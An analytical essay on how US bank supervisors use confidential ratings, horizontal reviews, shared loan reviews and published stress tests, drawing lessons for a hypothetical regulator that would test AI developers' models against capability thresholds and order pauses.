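A newer study by Beyhaghi and colleagues covered 25,245 Federal Reserve examinations of 2,593 bank holding companies from 2005 to 2023. Their model used each company's secret previous ratings, accounts and market data to explain 70 to 80 percent of the variation in ratings. Public data alone explained about 70 percent, according to their slides for a February 2026 conference.

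Some of the part of a rating that the model does not predict appears to reflect private information. Ratings departed further from the model's predictions when examiners visited the company in person, when they worked nearby, and when the company was not publicly traded. These differences were small, though. Ratings from on-site examinations were only 0.027 grades further from the prediction than ratings from remote ones. Some of the unpredicted part also depends on who the examiner is. If an examiner's ratings at other banks had been one grade tougher than predicted, the next bank could expect a rating about a quarter of a grade tougher than its condition suggested. Examiners' standards also changed over time. On average, their ratings were 0.28 grades more lenient than predicted during the global financial crisis and 0.08 grades tougher in 2014.

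Banks responded to these secret ratings. After a rating one grade worse than predicted, a company's assets were 5.9 percent smaller the next year, and its capital ratio was 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points higher. An unexpectedly lenient rating tended to precede more bad loans. A supervisor can therefore change a firm's behavior without telling the public anything, which supports the case for letting AI officials work in confidence.

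Rimmy Tomy, who co-wrote the study of the 1989 law, is more skeptical. In the conference slides *Supervising Failing Banks & Bank Supervision as Information Production*, Tomy (2026) objects that the unexplained part of a rating also contains random noise and the effects of anything the model left out. Using this unexplained part in further calculations can bias the results and make them look more certain than they are. Tomy suggests testing the public data and the signs of private information together in one model. The same criticism applies to the 1998 study, which also worked in two stages, although noise and omitted factors less easily explain bad news that investors came to share months later.

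*Supervising Failing Banks* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2025) found that supervisors foresee most bank failures with high accuracy. Tomy replies that predicting failure about a year ahead, as the ratings do, is not very hard. Simple accounting formulas can predict failure almost as well, and examiners may give the worst rating only once everyone can see that the bank is failing.

Examiners seem to know some things that investors don't, mostly bad things, but probably not as much as the secrecy might suggest. Publishing the ratings might not give investors all of this knowledge. DeYoung and colleagues point out that publication might make examinations more adversarial, which would make the ratings less informative.

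### The accountability objection

Secrecy keeps the public from judging how well supervisors do their work. When a bank fails, its examiners may have missed the problem, seen it but written the bank a weak letter, or written a strong letter that the bank ignored. Each possibility requires a different reform, and outsiders cannot tell which reform is needed without reading the letters. When no bank fails, they still cannot tell whether the examiners were skillful or lucky.

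The legal scholar Peter Conti-Brown argues for more disclosure in *The curse of confidential supervisory information* (Brookings, 2019). Consumers don't learn about practices that examiners know are hurting them. Bank investors don't see facts that other public companies would have to disclose, and well-run banks cannot use their good ratings to win investors' trust. Conti-Brown, who was writing a history of bank supervision, also reports that agencies withheld some records more than a century old and had destroyed others.

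Conti-Brown offers three remedies. The most extreme is to abolish confidential supervisory information. The second is to publish parts of it, such as final ratings or examination reports with the sensitive passages removed. The mildest is to preserve every record and publish it after a delay, as the Federal Reserve does with its deliberations on interest rates, which it releases after five years. He would prefer a delay of years but would accept decades. The OCC's proposed 25-year rule is a version of this remedy.

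Delayed release is the most promising of these for AI, because developers could speak freely now and officials would know that someone would eventually check their work. But instructions for getting a model to help build a biological weapon might still be dangerous after 25 years, so some AI findings would have to stay secret much longer than findings about a bank's loans.

Secrecy also has critics inside the industry. Gannon, Steele and Tahyar, a former Treasury official and two lawyers who advise banks, say they usually disagree about policy, but in *For Meaningful Reform to Take Root, Regulators Must Exit the Shadows* they argue that supervisors use confidentiality to protect themselves. They accept it for trade secrets and national security. Some people suspect that examiners have come to think like the bankers they oversee, others suspect them of pursuing their own political goals, and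 secrecy prevents anyone from finding out who is right.

Critics also dispute the legal basis for threatening banks with prosecution. According to *Are Banking Regulators Special* in Banking Perspectives, no federal statute explicitly bars people other than examiners from disclosing an examination. An AI law could avoid this dispute by stating plainly who must keep what secret.

*Transparency and Confidentiality* argues that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US financial reform after the 2008 crisis, already left too much doubt about whether regulators would keep firms' information confidential. It acknowledges that supervisors and banks have become more open, but says that disclosure at the wrong time could upset markets and undermine the law's goals. This is a reasonable objection to publishing a bank's file while the bank is in trouble, but a much weaker one to publishing it years after the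 trouble has passed.

Outsiders can do more with formal orders because they are public. Brookings' *Why is bank enforcement declining* (2026) used the agencies' published lists to count enforcement actions from 2015 to 2025. The number of banks fell from 6,182 to 4,336, so some decline in enforcement was expected. But Banking Dive reported that the Federal Reserve had the steepest decline of the three agencies, even though it lost the smallest share of its banks, 16 percent. Anyone can now ask the Federal Reserve why, but the lists don't show whether its examiners were handling more problems through secret letters instead.

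### The Wells Fargo asset cap

On February 2, 2018, the Federal Reserve capped the total assets of Wells Fargo, one of the largest US banks, until it improved its governance and risk management. The order was a response to "recent and widespread consumer abuses and other compliance breakdowns" (quoted in Reg Report's *Fed removes growth restriction on Wells Fargo*, 2025). It also required the company to have a third party review the improvements. Such a cap was unprecedented, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Asset Cap Lifted by Fed, Paving Way for Growth* (2025), and it lasted more than seven years.

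The Board voted unanimously to lift the cap on May 30, 2025, and announced the decision on June 3. The Federal Reserve said in *Wells Fargo is no longer subject to the asset growth restriction* (2025) that it had reviewed the company's repairs and the third-party assessments, made its own assessment of how the company was run, and concluded that Wells Fargo had met the conditions for removing the cap. Other parts of the 2018 order would stay in force until the company met their terms.

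Everyone could therefore see that Wells Fargo was under a restriction, broadly why, what it had to do, and when the restriction ended. Competitors could plan around a large rival that could not grow. The announcement gave the reviews' conclusions but not the reviews themselves, and the company's ratings and examination reports remained confidential. If the Federal Reserve lifted the cap two years too late, or too early, outsiders would struggle to prove it. Critics had to argue from the public record. When House Financial Services Committee Democrats wrote to the Federal Reserve about the company, for example, they cited other regulators' actions against it, including a $35 million fine from the Securities and Exchange Commission.

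A supervisory finding can stay secret while the order based on it is public. A consent order, for example, is one that the bank agrees to. Under the OCC's proposed rule, it is confidential during negotiations and becomes public once the bank and the OCC have both signed it, but the examiners' evidence does not become public with it.

Wells Fargo survived seven years under a widely publicized order without a ruinous run, so publicity does not necessarily destroy a bank. But Wells Fargo is one of the country's largest banks, and depositors might react differently to an order against a small one.

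An AI supervisor could likewise publish its orders and keep its findings confidential. Suppose officials test developer B's model in confidence and find that it has crossed the threshold for breaking into company networks. They could publicly order B to pause training until it has adequate safeguards and an outside reviewer has checked them. Developer A, which is deciding whether to keep its own promise to pause, would learn that B had to stop, but would not see B's test results or the elicitation methods behind them.

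The AI order would reveal more than the Wells Fargo order did, however. The public already knew about Wells Fargo's abuses of its customers, so the cap revealed little. If the thresholds are public, rivals and attackers can learn from an order to pause that B's model has reached a particular level of danger, even if the order doesn't describe how officials tested it. But if officials publish no order against developer C, A cannot tell whether C's model is below the threshold, whether officials are still discussing a finding with C in private, or whether they have tested the model at all.

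## Comparing rival banks through horizontal reviews

The Federal Reserve can use a horizontal review to examine how several large banks handle the same problem. Examiners ask each bank the same questions, compare the answers among themselves, and then write to each bank separately.

Outsiders can now follow these reviews step by step because the Federal Reserve released redacted versions of its internal manuals in December 2025 and January 2026. Its *LISCC Program Operating Manual* (2025) is for staff who supervise the eight largest US banking groups, with advice from the Large Institution Supervision Coordinating Committee (LISCC). Its *Large Financial Institution (LFI) Supervision Operating Manual* (2022) is for reviews that also include other large US banks and foreign banks. Both describe the process as it stood before October 2025, when the Federal Reserve told its staff to stop holding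 horizontal reviews without special approval.

### Choosing the subject

Each of the eight groups has a dedicated team of examiners. Other teams follow one subject, such as capital or liquidity, across all eight. A horizontal review needs both kinds of knowledge, because the subject team can see that one bank does something unusual, and the dedicated team may know a good reason for it.

Some reviews happen every year, including the large ones on capital and liquidity. Teams propose the rest, and a committee of senior officials approves one annual plan for all the banks. According to the LISCC manual, a subject may qualify because a team is worried about it or because nobody has examined it recently. It may also qualify because of an enforcement action, a problem another regulator found, or a risk event "at the firm or a peer firm".

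Trouble at one bank is an accepted reason to examine its competitors. The reason for a review is recorded in an internal plan that the competitors never see. But such trouble is only one of several factors officials may consider, and the manual doesn't require them to examine the other banks or to do so by a certain date. A threshold rule for AI would probably need both requirements.

Horizontal reviews also take time to arrange, so the Federal Reserve prefers to examine a single bank when the matter is urgent. It can then send as few as three examiners, announce the visit by email, and skip testing individual transactions. After developer A's report that its model could break into practice networks, an AI supervisor might do better to run several of these quick examinations at once than to wait for a full horizontal review.

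When supervisors know too little about a practice to judge it, they can begin with a topical study, in which they gather information from one or more banks but issue no findings. They may show the results to other agencies, but they need a senior official's approval before showing them to a bank's managers. Based on what they learn, they may conduct an examination or decide they don't need one.

### One team or several

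Supervisors can staff a horizontal review in two ways. In a "common team" review, the same examiners visit every bank. In a "common scope" review, each bank gets a different team, but all the teams work to the same objectives. The Federal Reserve suggests a common team when an activity is new, or when supervisors have a lot to learn about it, because one group can then see the full range of bank practices.

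Separate teams can work at the same time, but they make the comparison less reliable. Beyhaghi and colleagues found that some examiners grade more harshly than others, so one bank may look worse than another only because it had a stricter team. Likewise, if one team of officials tests B's AI model and another tests C's, the more skillful team may get a higher score from an equally capable model.

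Examiners can also adjust the questions for a particular bank, for example if it already has an open finding on the subject. This avoids wasted work, but each adjustment makes the answers a little harder to compare. The timing can vary too, since some reviews cover all the banks at once while others let each team finish at any point within a set period. A difference of three months may not matter much for banks, but with AI developers it could mean that officials were comparing one company's old model with another's new one.

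### From the first letter to the comparison

Banks in a review all follow much the same timetable. In this table, "start" and "close" are the first and last days of the main examination work.

| When | What supervisors do | What the bank sees |
|---|---|---|
| At least 50 days before the start | Debate the plan, which lists the banks, the questions and the tests | Nothing |
| At least 37 days before the start | Send each bank a letter with the goals, the dates and a list of documents to supply | Its own letter |
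| Between the start and the close | Read documents, test transactions and interview staff | Meetings, agendas and presentations |
| Within 7 days after the close | Draft each examiner's conclusions | Nothing |
| Within 21 days after the close | Draft a memo on each bank | Nothing |
| About 35 days after the close | Debate the proposed findings | Nothing |
| Within 60 days after the close | Hold a final meeting with each bank and send its results | Its own letter |

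After each bank has its own memo, and before the letters, the examiner who leads the whole review writes another memo comparing all the banks. This memo is probably the most sensitive document in the process, since it puts competitors' weaknesses side by side.

Senior staff then debate the findings in a meeting called a vetting. Reviews under the 2022 manual typically have two vettings. In the first, staff consider each bank separately, and in the second, a steering group of roughly five to ten people considers the whole review. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC Program Supervisory Cycle*, an older public account of the process, says supervisors often use vettings to compare similar problems at several banks. If two banks have the same gap in their deposit forecasts and examiners want to criticize only one, someone at the vetting should ask why.

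The process gives dissenting examiners some protection. A lead examiner may comment on a colleague's conclusions but may not rewrite them. A separate record tracks every proposed finding through each stage of review and shows who wanted to change it and why. If people at the vetting still disagree, more senior officials decide. An AI supervisor would need a record like this because testers might believe a model had crossed a threshold while their superiors, who would have to order a costly pause, did not.

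All this care makes the process slow. If the examination lasts four weeks, about four and a half months can pass between the debate over the plan and the last letter. That may be acceptable for a weakness in deposit forecasts, but it is probably too slow for AI.

### What each bank receives

When a review covers both groups of large banks, the examiners leading it draft a template letter, and the examiner responsible for each bank adds the findings about that bank. Competitors may therefore receive partly identical letters. Letters to the eight largest banking groups also give an overall grade of satisfactory, needs improvement or unsatisfactory.

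Under the manuals, a bank sees only its own letters and the agendas and presentations from its meetings. The Federal Reserve states, "Internal deliverables are never shared with firms." The cross-firm memo goes to participants in the vetting, including senior staff from the subject team and the dedicated teams. Other bank regulators can see some documents through a shared computer system, but the list of documents staff must post there includes the plan and the letters, not the cross-firm memo.

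Supervisors can warn one bank about what they have seen at others. They may write that examiners noticed a weakness at several banks and plan to look into it further, and that the bank should do its own check. They can also send a separate "Dear CEO" letter about a practice that worries them at some banks and may exist at others. After a 2022 review of liquidity, for instance, supervisors told the largest banking groups that some depositors, especially wholesale customers and wealth management clients, had become quicker to move their money for better interest rates. They expected each group to consider what this meant for its own deposits.

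Until recently, examiners could not put optional advice in writing, so they had to mention it in the closing meeting. In the manual's example, an examiner remarks that many banks of similar size hold a review after using their emergency funding plans. The examiner also had to explain that nobody would check whether the bank had followed the suggestion.

An AI supervisor could use a "Dear CEO" letter to tell developers B and C that models may be better at attacking networks than simple tests suggest, and ask them to retest with better tools and more time. This would be much faster than examining each company. However, the more precisely officials described the danger, the more they would reveal about developer A.

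After the letters go out, supervisors mostly deal with each bank separately again. A bank with findings generally has 45 days to submit a plan to fix them, and the Federal Reserve usually replies within 30 days. Examiners then record the bank's progress at least every 90 days. They seldom hold another horizontal review to check whether all the banks have fixed their problems. The lack of a second review does little harm in banking, but if AI developers had agreed to pause together, officials would need to keep the comparison between them up to date.

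### What banks learn from a range of practice

Supervisors can also give banks a "range of practice", an anonymized account of how the reviewed firms handle a subject, from weakest to strongest. They may publish it or, after several people at the Board have reviewed it, attach it to a bank's letter.

The best-known published example is the Federal Reserve's *Capital Planning at Large Bank Holding Companies* (2013). It came from annual reviews of how the largest banking groups estimate the capital they would need in a crisis. The 2013 review covered 18 groups. The paper explains what supervisors expect and describes stronger and weaker practices that examiners had seen.

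One part covers the hypothetical crises that banks design for themselves. Banks with stronger practices chose crises that would hit their own weak points, such as the failure of an important trading partner or a slump in a region where they had lent heavily. Banks with weaker practices relied on a general recession that could have applied to any bank. Another part covers the models that banks use to predict their losses. Some banks with weaker practices could not identify all the models they were using.

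A bank that reads the paper can work out roughly where it stands and how to improve, but not which competitors were weak, how much money they expected to lose, or how their models work. The paper leaves out names and mostly uses words like "some" instead of exact numbers. In effect, the Federal Reserve shared the idea behind a good practice without the details that made it valuable to the bank that developed it.

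Horizontal reviews could also work for comparing how developers elicit their models' capabilities. Officials might report that the stronger developers give their models specialized tools and many attempts at each task, while the weaker ones ask once and record the answer. A weaker developer could then improve its tests without seeing a stronger one's tools. If the report were published, criminals could read it too, but such general advice would add little to what they could guess.

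A more basic limitation of a range of practice is that it only compares firms with one another, so even the best developer's testing may not be good enough.

### One loan, several banks

The Shared National Credit Program comes closer to sending one finding to several rivals. When a company wants to borrow more than a single bank is willing to risk, several banks may lend the money together. One of them, the agent, arranges the loan and deals with the borrower, and the others each take a share. If examiners reviewed the loan separately at each bank, they would duplicate work and might reach different conclusions.

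The Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the OCC therefore set up the program in 1977 to review such loans jointly. It now covers loans and commitments of at least $100 million that three or more supervised institutions share. Examiners choose a sample and review most of the evidence at the agent bank. They judge how likely the borrower is to repay and either pass the loan or assign it one of several grades of trouble, from "special mention" to "loss". The agencies then give the result to the banks that share the loan.

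The agencies' report for 2024 counted 6,699 borrowers and $6.5 trillion in commitments. About 9 percent of that total was in loans that examiners graded below a pass. The report does not name the borrowers or show how much trouble each bank was in.

The program shows that officials can examine something once, reach one conclusion and give it to several competitors without revealing the rest of any competitor's business. But the banks all own part of the same loan, so if the borrower is in trouble, they all have a problem. Developers A, B and C each have their own model, so finding that A's can break into networks gives officials a good reason to check B's but does not prove that B's can do the same.

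The comparison fits AI better where developers do share something. Suppose B and C both build products on the same freely available model, and officials find that its safeguards are easy to remove. One test would then produce a finding that applied to both companies, and officials could tell them both without revealing either one's secrets.

### Whether banks measure the same risk alike

A comparison is useful only if the firms' figures measure the same thing. Public, detailed capital rules help with this, but large banks can use their own models for part of the calculation, so they can arrive at different figures for the same risks.

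The rules use risk weights to require more capital for riskier assets. A $100 loan with a risk weight of 50 percent counts as $50 of risk-weighted assets. A bank's capital ratio is its capital divided by its total risk-weighted assets. So if a bank's models make its loans look safer, its capital ratio goes up, even though it has not raised any capital.

The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors that sets international capital standards, tested how much banks' risk models differ. For *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Market Risk* (2013), it gave 15 large banks the same imaginary collections of trades and asked how much capital each collection would require. For the most varied collection, the answers ranged from about €13 million to €34 million. Part of the spread arose because some national supervisors had set stricter requirements than others.

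The committee looked at ordinary lending later that year, in *Analysis of Risk-Weighted Assets for Credit Risk in the Banking Book* (2013). It began with data on more than 100 banks, whose average risk weights varied considerably. Up to three-quarters of this variation arose because some banks held riskier assets than others. The rest came from differences in how banks and their supervisors applied the rules.

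The committee asked 32 international banks to assess the risk of the same governments, banks and large companies. The banks mostly agreed on how to rank these borrowers by risk, but disagreed about how risky they were. The committee then calculated how much a capital ratio of 10 percent would change if each bank replaced its own estimates with typical ones. The ratio would move by no more than one percentage point for 22 of the 32 banks, but could move by about two points in either direction for the most extreme banks.

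The choice of risk model can change a bank's capital ratio even when the bank itself stays the same. A bank with $10 of capital and $100 of risk-weighted assets has a ratio of 10 percent. If more cautious models put its risk-weighted assets at $125, the ratio falls to 8 percent. If more optimistic ones put them at $83, it rises to about 12 percent.

A threshold rule is hard to apply if firms agree on how risks rank but not on how large they are. A supervisor can then tell which borrower is riskiest, or perhaps which AI model is most dangerous, but not reliably whether any of them has crossed a fixed line. The banks disagreed partly because governments and large companies rarely default, so there was little evidence to correct a bad estimate. AI developers have even less evidence about catastrophes that have never happened. But they can repeatedly test whether a model breaks into a practice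 network, and a supervisor can require them all to use the same test.

The Basel tests do not show whether banks made honest mistakes or skewed their estimates in their own favor. Matthew Plosser and João Santos, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, investigated this in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018). They used loans in the Shared National Credit Program, because each bank that shares a loan reports its own estimate of the chance that the borrower will default. The borrower is the same, so its true risk cannot explain why one bank's estimate is lower than another's.

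Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital reported lower risks than other banks in the same loan. Honest mistakes should be unrelated to a bank's capital, but these banks gain most from a low estimate because it makes their capital ratios look healthier. The pattern persisted when the economists allowed for lasting differences between banks, so it was not just that consistently optimistic banks happened to hold less capital. It was stronger for large, risky and opaque loans, where a low estimate saves a bank more or is harder to challenge.

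A bank that believes its own risk estimates should charge higher interest on loans it considers riskier. Estimates from banks with little capital were also worse at explaining the interest rates on their loans, which suggests that those estimates contained less real information. An earlier version of the study, from 2014, put the difference in estimated default risk at up to one percentage point across a bank's loans. A difference that large could raise the capital ratio on a typical set of loans by as much as a third.

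This evidence does not prove that anyone deliberately lied. A bank under pressure may choose the more convenient of two defensible methods without much thought. But the effect is the same either way, and it would probably be worse for AI. A developer just below a threshold has a strong reason to stop improving its test once it gets the answer it wants. If officials only compared the developers' own results, they might reward the company that tested least, so they would need to test at least some of the models themselves.

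### The objection that comparison makes banks alike

Some critics think horizontal reviews create unwritten rules. Suppose examiners notice that six of the eight largest banks handle a problem the same way, and they ask the other two why they do it differently. Those two could defend their methods, but copying the rest is easier, and soon all eight use the same method. No law required the change, and the public never had a chance to comment on it. Any flaw in that method now affects all eight banks.

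Others complain that examiners compare every bank with the best one, not the average. A bank that was acceptable last year then becomes deficient because a competitor has improved. This raises standards, but it can force a bank to spend money on a refinement that makes little difference to its safety. It could also make the leading bank unpopular with its rivals and give it a reason to stop innovating.

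Resolution plans, also called living wills, provide some evidence for the objection. They describe how authorities could wind up a large bank if it failed. In 2024, the agencies asked the eight largest banking groups to improve how they tested their plans, how they would get approvals from foreign authorities, and how they would raise extra money in an emergency. *A Lighter Supervisory Touch, But Not A Lower Bar* (Wellman, 2026), a commentary from the law firm Moore & Van Allen, reports that the groups responded in largely consistent ways in their 2025 plans. Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, objects that some of these expectations come from supervisors' guidance and not from the law. He also doubts that detailed plans would be much use, because a real failure would probably unfold differently.

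The Federal Reserve tells its examiners that guidance lacks the force of law, that it often just gives examples of acceptable practice, and that the agency does not take enforcement actions based on it. A notice in the Federal Register (2021) cites a 2018 joint statement in which the banking agencies explained the difference between guidance and rules. This is correct but not very reassuring to a bank, because the people who describe good practice also set the bank's rating, and few managers would want to test whether ignoring the guidance would lower it.

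A better approach is to state the standard before comparing banks. *Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (Aiken and Williams, 2025), the memo that first restricted horizontal reviews, told examiners to measure banks against supervisory expectations, not against the practice they considered best in the group. Guynn and Williams repeated this in April 2026. Under this approach, examiners can still compare banks to learn what is possible and to spot unusual ones, but they do not fail a bank merely for being different.

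The objection is much stronger for safeguards than for measurements. There may be several good ways to protect a bank from a run, or to keep a dangerous AI model secure, and it would be a mistake to make every firm choose the same one. There is less reason to let every firm measure danger in its own way. The Basel Committee found that banks using their own models reported widely different risks for the same assets, and Plosser and Santos found that banks with less capital tended to report lower risks for the same loans. An AI supervisor could reasonably insist on common measurements while letting developers choose their own safeguards.

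### Fewer reviews, but more for banks to see

In October 2025 Aiken and Williams told the teams that supervise large banks to stop holding horizontal reviews unless the Deputy Director of Supervision decided that the benefit of a particular review to the safety of the banks or the stability of the US financial system justified holding it. Guynn and Williams kept this restriction in April 2026. It is not a complete ban, and in February 2026 the Federal Reserve's *Large Banking Organization Supervision (non-LISCC)* page still listed horizontal examinations among the Fed's activities for large US banks outside the top eight.

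The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the review, even though much of the benefit is hard to know in advance. Supervisors often compare banks to find out whether there is a problem. An official who must approve each comparison may also reject one because a bank objects to the cost. If AI officials needed similar approval before checking B and C, they could lose the weeks when the check would be most useful.

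In a change in the opposite direction, the same memos now require supervisors to give the reviewed banks the results in confidence, "including comparisons across the in-scope institutions". Under the older manuals, banks received at most a warning or an anonymized range of practice. In 2020 the Federal Reserve refused to let banks compare their letters with one another, but it now proposes to give them comparisons itself.

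The memos do not specify how detailed these comparisons should be or whether they should name the banks. But the principle is useful for a pause rule. Developer A needs to know how its rivals compare with it, and officials could give all the developers this information at the same time, without any developer sending its test results to another. The officials could also leave out how each model achieved its score.

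The latest feedback on living wills also suggests that supervisors are relying less on comparison. Unusually, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC publish their feedback letters, so anyone can see the result for each bank. A plan can have a shortcoming or, more seriously, a deficiency. If a bank fails to correct a deficiency, the agencies can restrict its business and may eventually make it sell some of its operations. Their joint announcement of May 22, *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), reported no shortcomings or deficiencies in the 2025 plans from the eight largest banking groups and 56 foreign ones. It also reported that Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup had fixed weaknesses related to derivatives that the agencies had found in their 2023 plans.

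This was a marked change, because according to Wellman at least some of the eight groups had received a shortcoming in every earlier round. The agencies also gave much less instruction about the next plans, telling most groups only to keep improving their testing and emergency strategies and to adjust to changes in markets and their own businesses. Wellman thinks the agencies may be moving from comparing banks with common practices to judging each one on its own terms, partly because they have fewer staff. Gould still thought the agencies were asking for too much, and abstained when the FDIC's board voted on the letters.

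The agencies relied partly on the banks' own risk managers and auditors when they decided that the four groups had fixed the derivatives problem, and Plosser and Santos give good reasons to be careful with banks' accounts of themselves. The banks may well have earned their clean results after years of practice. The agencies expect to test more of the banks' capabilities themselves when they review the next full plans, due in 2027.

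## Stress tests: the same scenario for every large bank

A stress test projects each bank's losses and capital under the same hypothetical crisis. The Federal Reserve runs one every year with its own models, so a bank cannot improve its result by being optimistic about its own borrowers. The Fed publishes the results under each bank's name and normally uses them to set how much capital the bank must hold.

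### From a scenario to a capital ratio

Officials begin by writing a scenario that describes a severe recession through 28 variables, such as unemployment and house prices. Every bank faces the same 28, according to *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability*, a staff memo to the Federal Reserve Board by Aiken, Williams and colleagues (2025). In the 2026 scenario, unemployment rises by 5.5 percentage points to 10 percent, house prices fall by 30 percent, commercial property prices by 39 percent and share prices by 58 percent. Banks that trade heavily also face a sudden shock to market prices, and some must absorb the default of their largest trading partner.

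Each bank gives the Federal Reserve detailed data on its loans, securities and income. The Federal Reserve feeds the data and the scenario into models, such as one that estimates credit card losses, to project the bank's results over nine quarters. Officials subtract the bank's projected expenses and losses from its projected revenue. They then calculate its capital ratio at the end of each quarter, and the lowest of these ratios matters most.

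The main ratio counts only common equity tier 1 capital, which is mostly money from shareholders and profits that the bank has kept. In the June 2026 results, the Federal Reserve (2026) projected that 32 banks would together lose nearly $708 billion. Their combined ratio would fall from 12.8 percent to 11.2 percent before recovering, and every bank would stay above the legal minimum of 4.5 percent. (The 2025 test covered only 22 banks, because the smaller ones among them generally take part every other year.)

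The Federal Reserve has long published the scenario and the results, but until recently it kept much of the method in between to itself.

| Part of the test | Before October 2025 | Under the 2025 proposals, which the Board largely adopted in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | Published by February 15, with no chance to comment | Draft published for comment around October 15, final version by February 15 |
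| Models | General descriptions, some of the structure, and lists of the most important variables | Equations, variables, coefficients, assumptions and known limitations |
| Changes to the models | Decided internally | Published for comment first if they are large enough |
| Each bank's detailed loan data | Secret | Secret |
| Each bank's projected losses and capital | Published | Published |

Under the old timetable, the test used each bank's balance sheet as of December 31, and the scenario came out a few weeks later, so a bank could not rearrange its loans to suit the scenario.

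### The first test, in 2009

In early 2009, many investors feared that large US banks were insolvent, and outsiders could not tell which ones. The Federal Reserve and the other banking agencies tested the 19 largest banking groups, which held about two-thirds of the assets in the US banking system. They projected that the 19 would lose about $600 billion over two years in a recession worse than most economists expected. Ten of the groups needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital, including about $34 billion for Bank of America.

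On May 7, 2009, the agencies published these figures for each group by name, including its projected losses on each main type of loan. Examiners normally kept such estimates secret. The ten groups had six months to raise the money, and the Treasury had promised to provide whatever they could not raise from investors. Nine raised it by November, and the tenth, the car lender GMAC, needed the Treasury's help.

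Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, studied how the groups' share prices moved around the announcements, after adjusting for movements in the wider market. Investors had mostly worked out which banks would be short of capital, but not by how much. Shares in banks with larger shortfalls than expected did worse. The economists concluded that the test had helped to calm the panic by giving investors information they needed.

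Their study is good evidence that the supervisors knew something investors did not, but weaker evidence that publication alone ended the panic, because investors also knew that the Treasury would support any bank that fell short. Europe's experience also suggests that publishing results isn't enough. European supervisors tested 91 banks in July 2010 and failed only seven. The two largest Irish banks passed, and within months Ireland needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks.

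### How the result became a rule

The 2009 test was an emergency measure. Congress made stress tests permanent in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which requires the Federal Reserve to test the largest banks every year and publish a summary of the results. Its Board adopted detailed rules in 2012. During the 2010s, the Board could also object to a bank's plans to pay dividends and buy back shares if the test suggested the bank would be left with too little capital.

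In 2020 the Board replaced that yes-or-no decision with a formula for the stress capital buffer, an extra layer of capital that each bank must hold on top of the minimum. The Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) gives the calculation:

Stress capital buffer = (starting capital ratio − lowest projected capital ratio) + four quarters of planned dividends as a percentage of risk-weighted assets

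If the answer is below 2.5 percent, the buffer is 2.5 percent.

Suppose a bank has $1,000 billion of risk-weighted assets and $120 billion of common equity, a ratio of 12.0 percent. In the test, its ratio falls to a low of 9.2 percent, a drop of 2.8 percentage points. It plans to pay $4 billion in dividends over the next four quarters, or 0.4 percent of its risk-weighted assets. Its buffer is therefore 2.8 + 0.4 = 3.2 percent, which is above the 2.5 percent floor. If a safer bank planned the same dividends but its ratio fell by only 1.5 points, the formula would give 1.9 percent, and the bank would have to hold 2.5 percent because of the floor.

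The first bank must add its 3.2 percent to the ordinary minimum of 4.5 percent, so it needs a ratio of at least 7.7 percent. The largest banks also have a surcharge for their importance to the financial system. A bank that falls short faces limits on shareholder payouts and executive bonuses, according to American Banker's *Fed sets this year's capital requirements for large banks*.

These limits tighten in steps. If our bank's actual ratio fell to 7.0 percent, it would still have 2.5 points of its 3.2-point buffer, or 78 percent, and could pay out no more than 60 percent of a measure of its recent profits. If its ratio fell to 5.0 percent, it would have only 16 percent of its buffer left and generally could not pay out anything. The bank would know these limits in advance, and no official would have to decide during a crisis whether to be strict.

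The formula was more lenient in one respect. The Federal Reserve had previously assumed that a bank would keep paying all its planned dividends and buying back shares throughout the crisis, so the bank needed enough capital for nine quarters of these payments. The buffer covers only four quarters of dividends and no buybacks.

### Should officials publish the results?

Publication helped in 2009 but could do harm in calmer times. Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner explain why in *Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (2018), a theoretical study of what a regulator should reveal about banks.

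Secrecy about asset values can work as a kind of insurance for banks, and publishing the values removes it. Suppose four banks must each sell an asset for at least $100 to stay in business. The assets are worth $130, $120, $90 and $80, but neither the banks nor the buyers know which is which. Buyers therefore pay the average, $105, and all four banks survive. If a regulator published the true values, the two weaker banks could get only $90 and $80 and would fail.

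Now suppose a recession makes each asset worth $10 less. The average value falls to $95, and at that price all four banks fail. If the regulator reveals which bank is the weakest, buyers will pay about $103 for each of the other three assets, and those three banks survive. If the regulator publishes everything, only two survive. The regulator therefore does best by saying nothing in good times and, in bad times, revealing just enough to restore confidence in most of the banks.

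The best policy is more complicated if banks know what their own assets are worth, since a strong bank may refuse to sell at the average price. The theory still fits the history quite well. In 2009 investors already distrusted nearly every large bank, so there was little insurance left that publishing the results could destroy.

It also leaves out an important reason to publish every year. The banks in the example cannot change what their assets are worth, but real banks choose their risks and may choose more carefully if investors will see the result. Aiken and colleagues make this argument for publishing more about the tests, which would let investors and trading partners judge each bank's risks better.

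### Should officials publish the model?

A bank that knows exactly how the Federal Reserve's model calculates losses can look for risks that the model misses. Suppose the model assumes that all loans on commercial property would lose 8 percent in a crisis, when loans on offices would really lose 12 percent and loans on warehouses 4 percent. If a bank with $50 billion in warehouse loans switches to office loans, which pay more interest, its projected loss stays at $4 billion, so its buffer doesn't change, but its true loss triples from $2 billion to $6 billion.

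This can happen without anyone at the bank being dishonest. Managers compare the profit on each business with the capital it requires, and some risky businesses look attractive because the model's mistakes set their capital requirements too low. If several banks make the same comparison, they will all move into the same neglected risk.

The usual answer is to keep the model secret, but Leitner and Basil Williams found in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (2023) that a bank may then avoid making a sound but unusual loan because it can't predict how the test will treat the loan and fears failing. The regulator can reduce this problem by making the test easier to pass, but disclosing some of the model may still be better, for example if a capital shortage at a bank would do little harm. The right amount of secrecy therefore depends on whether bad loans or missed good ones are the greater concern.

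Keeping the model secret probably also becomes less effective over time, because a bank that sees its own and its competitors' results every year can gradually work out which businesses the model projects relatively small losses for.

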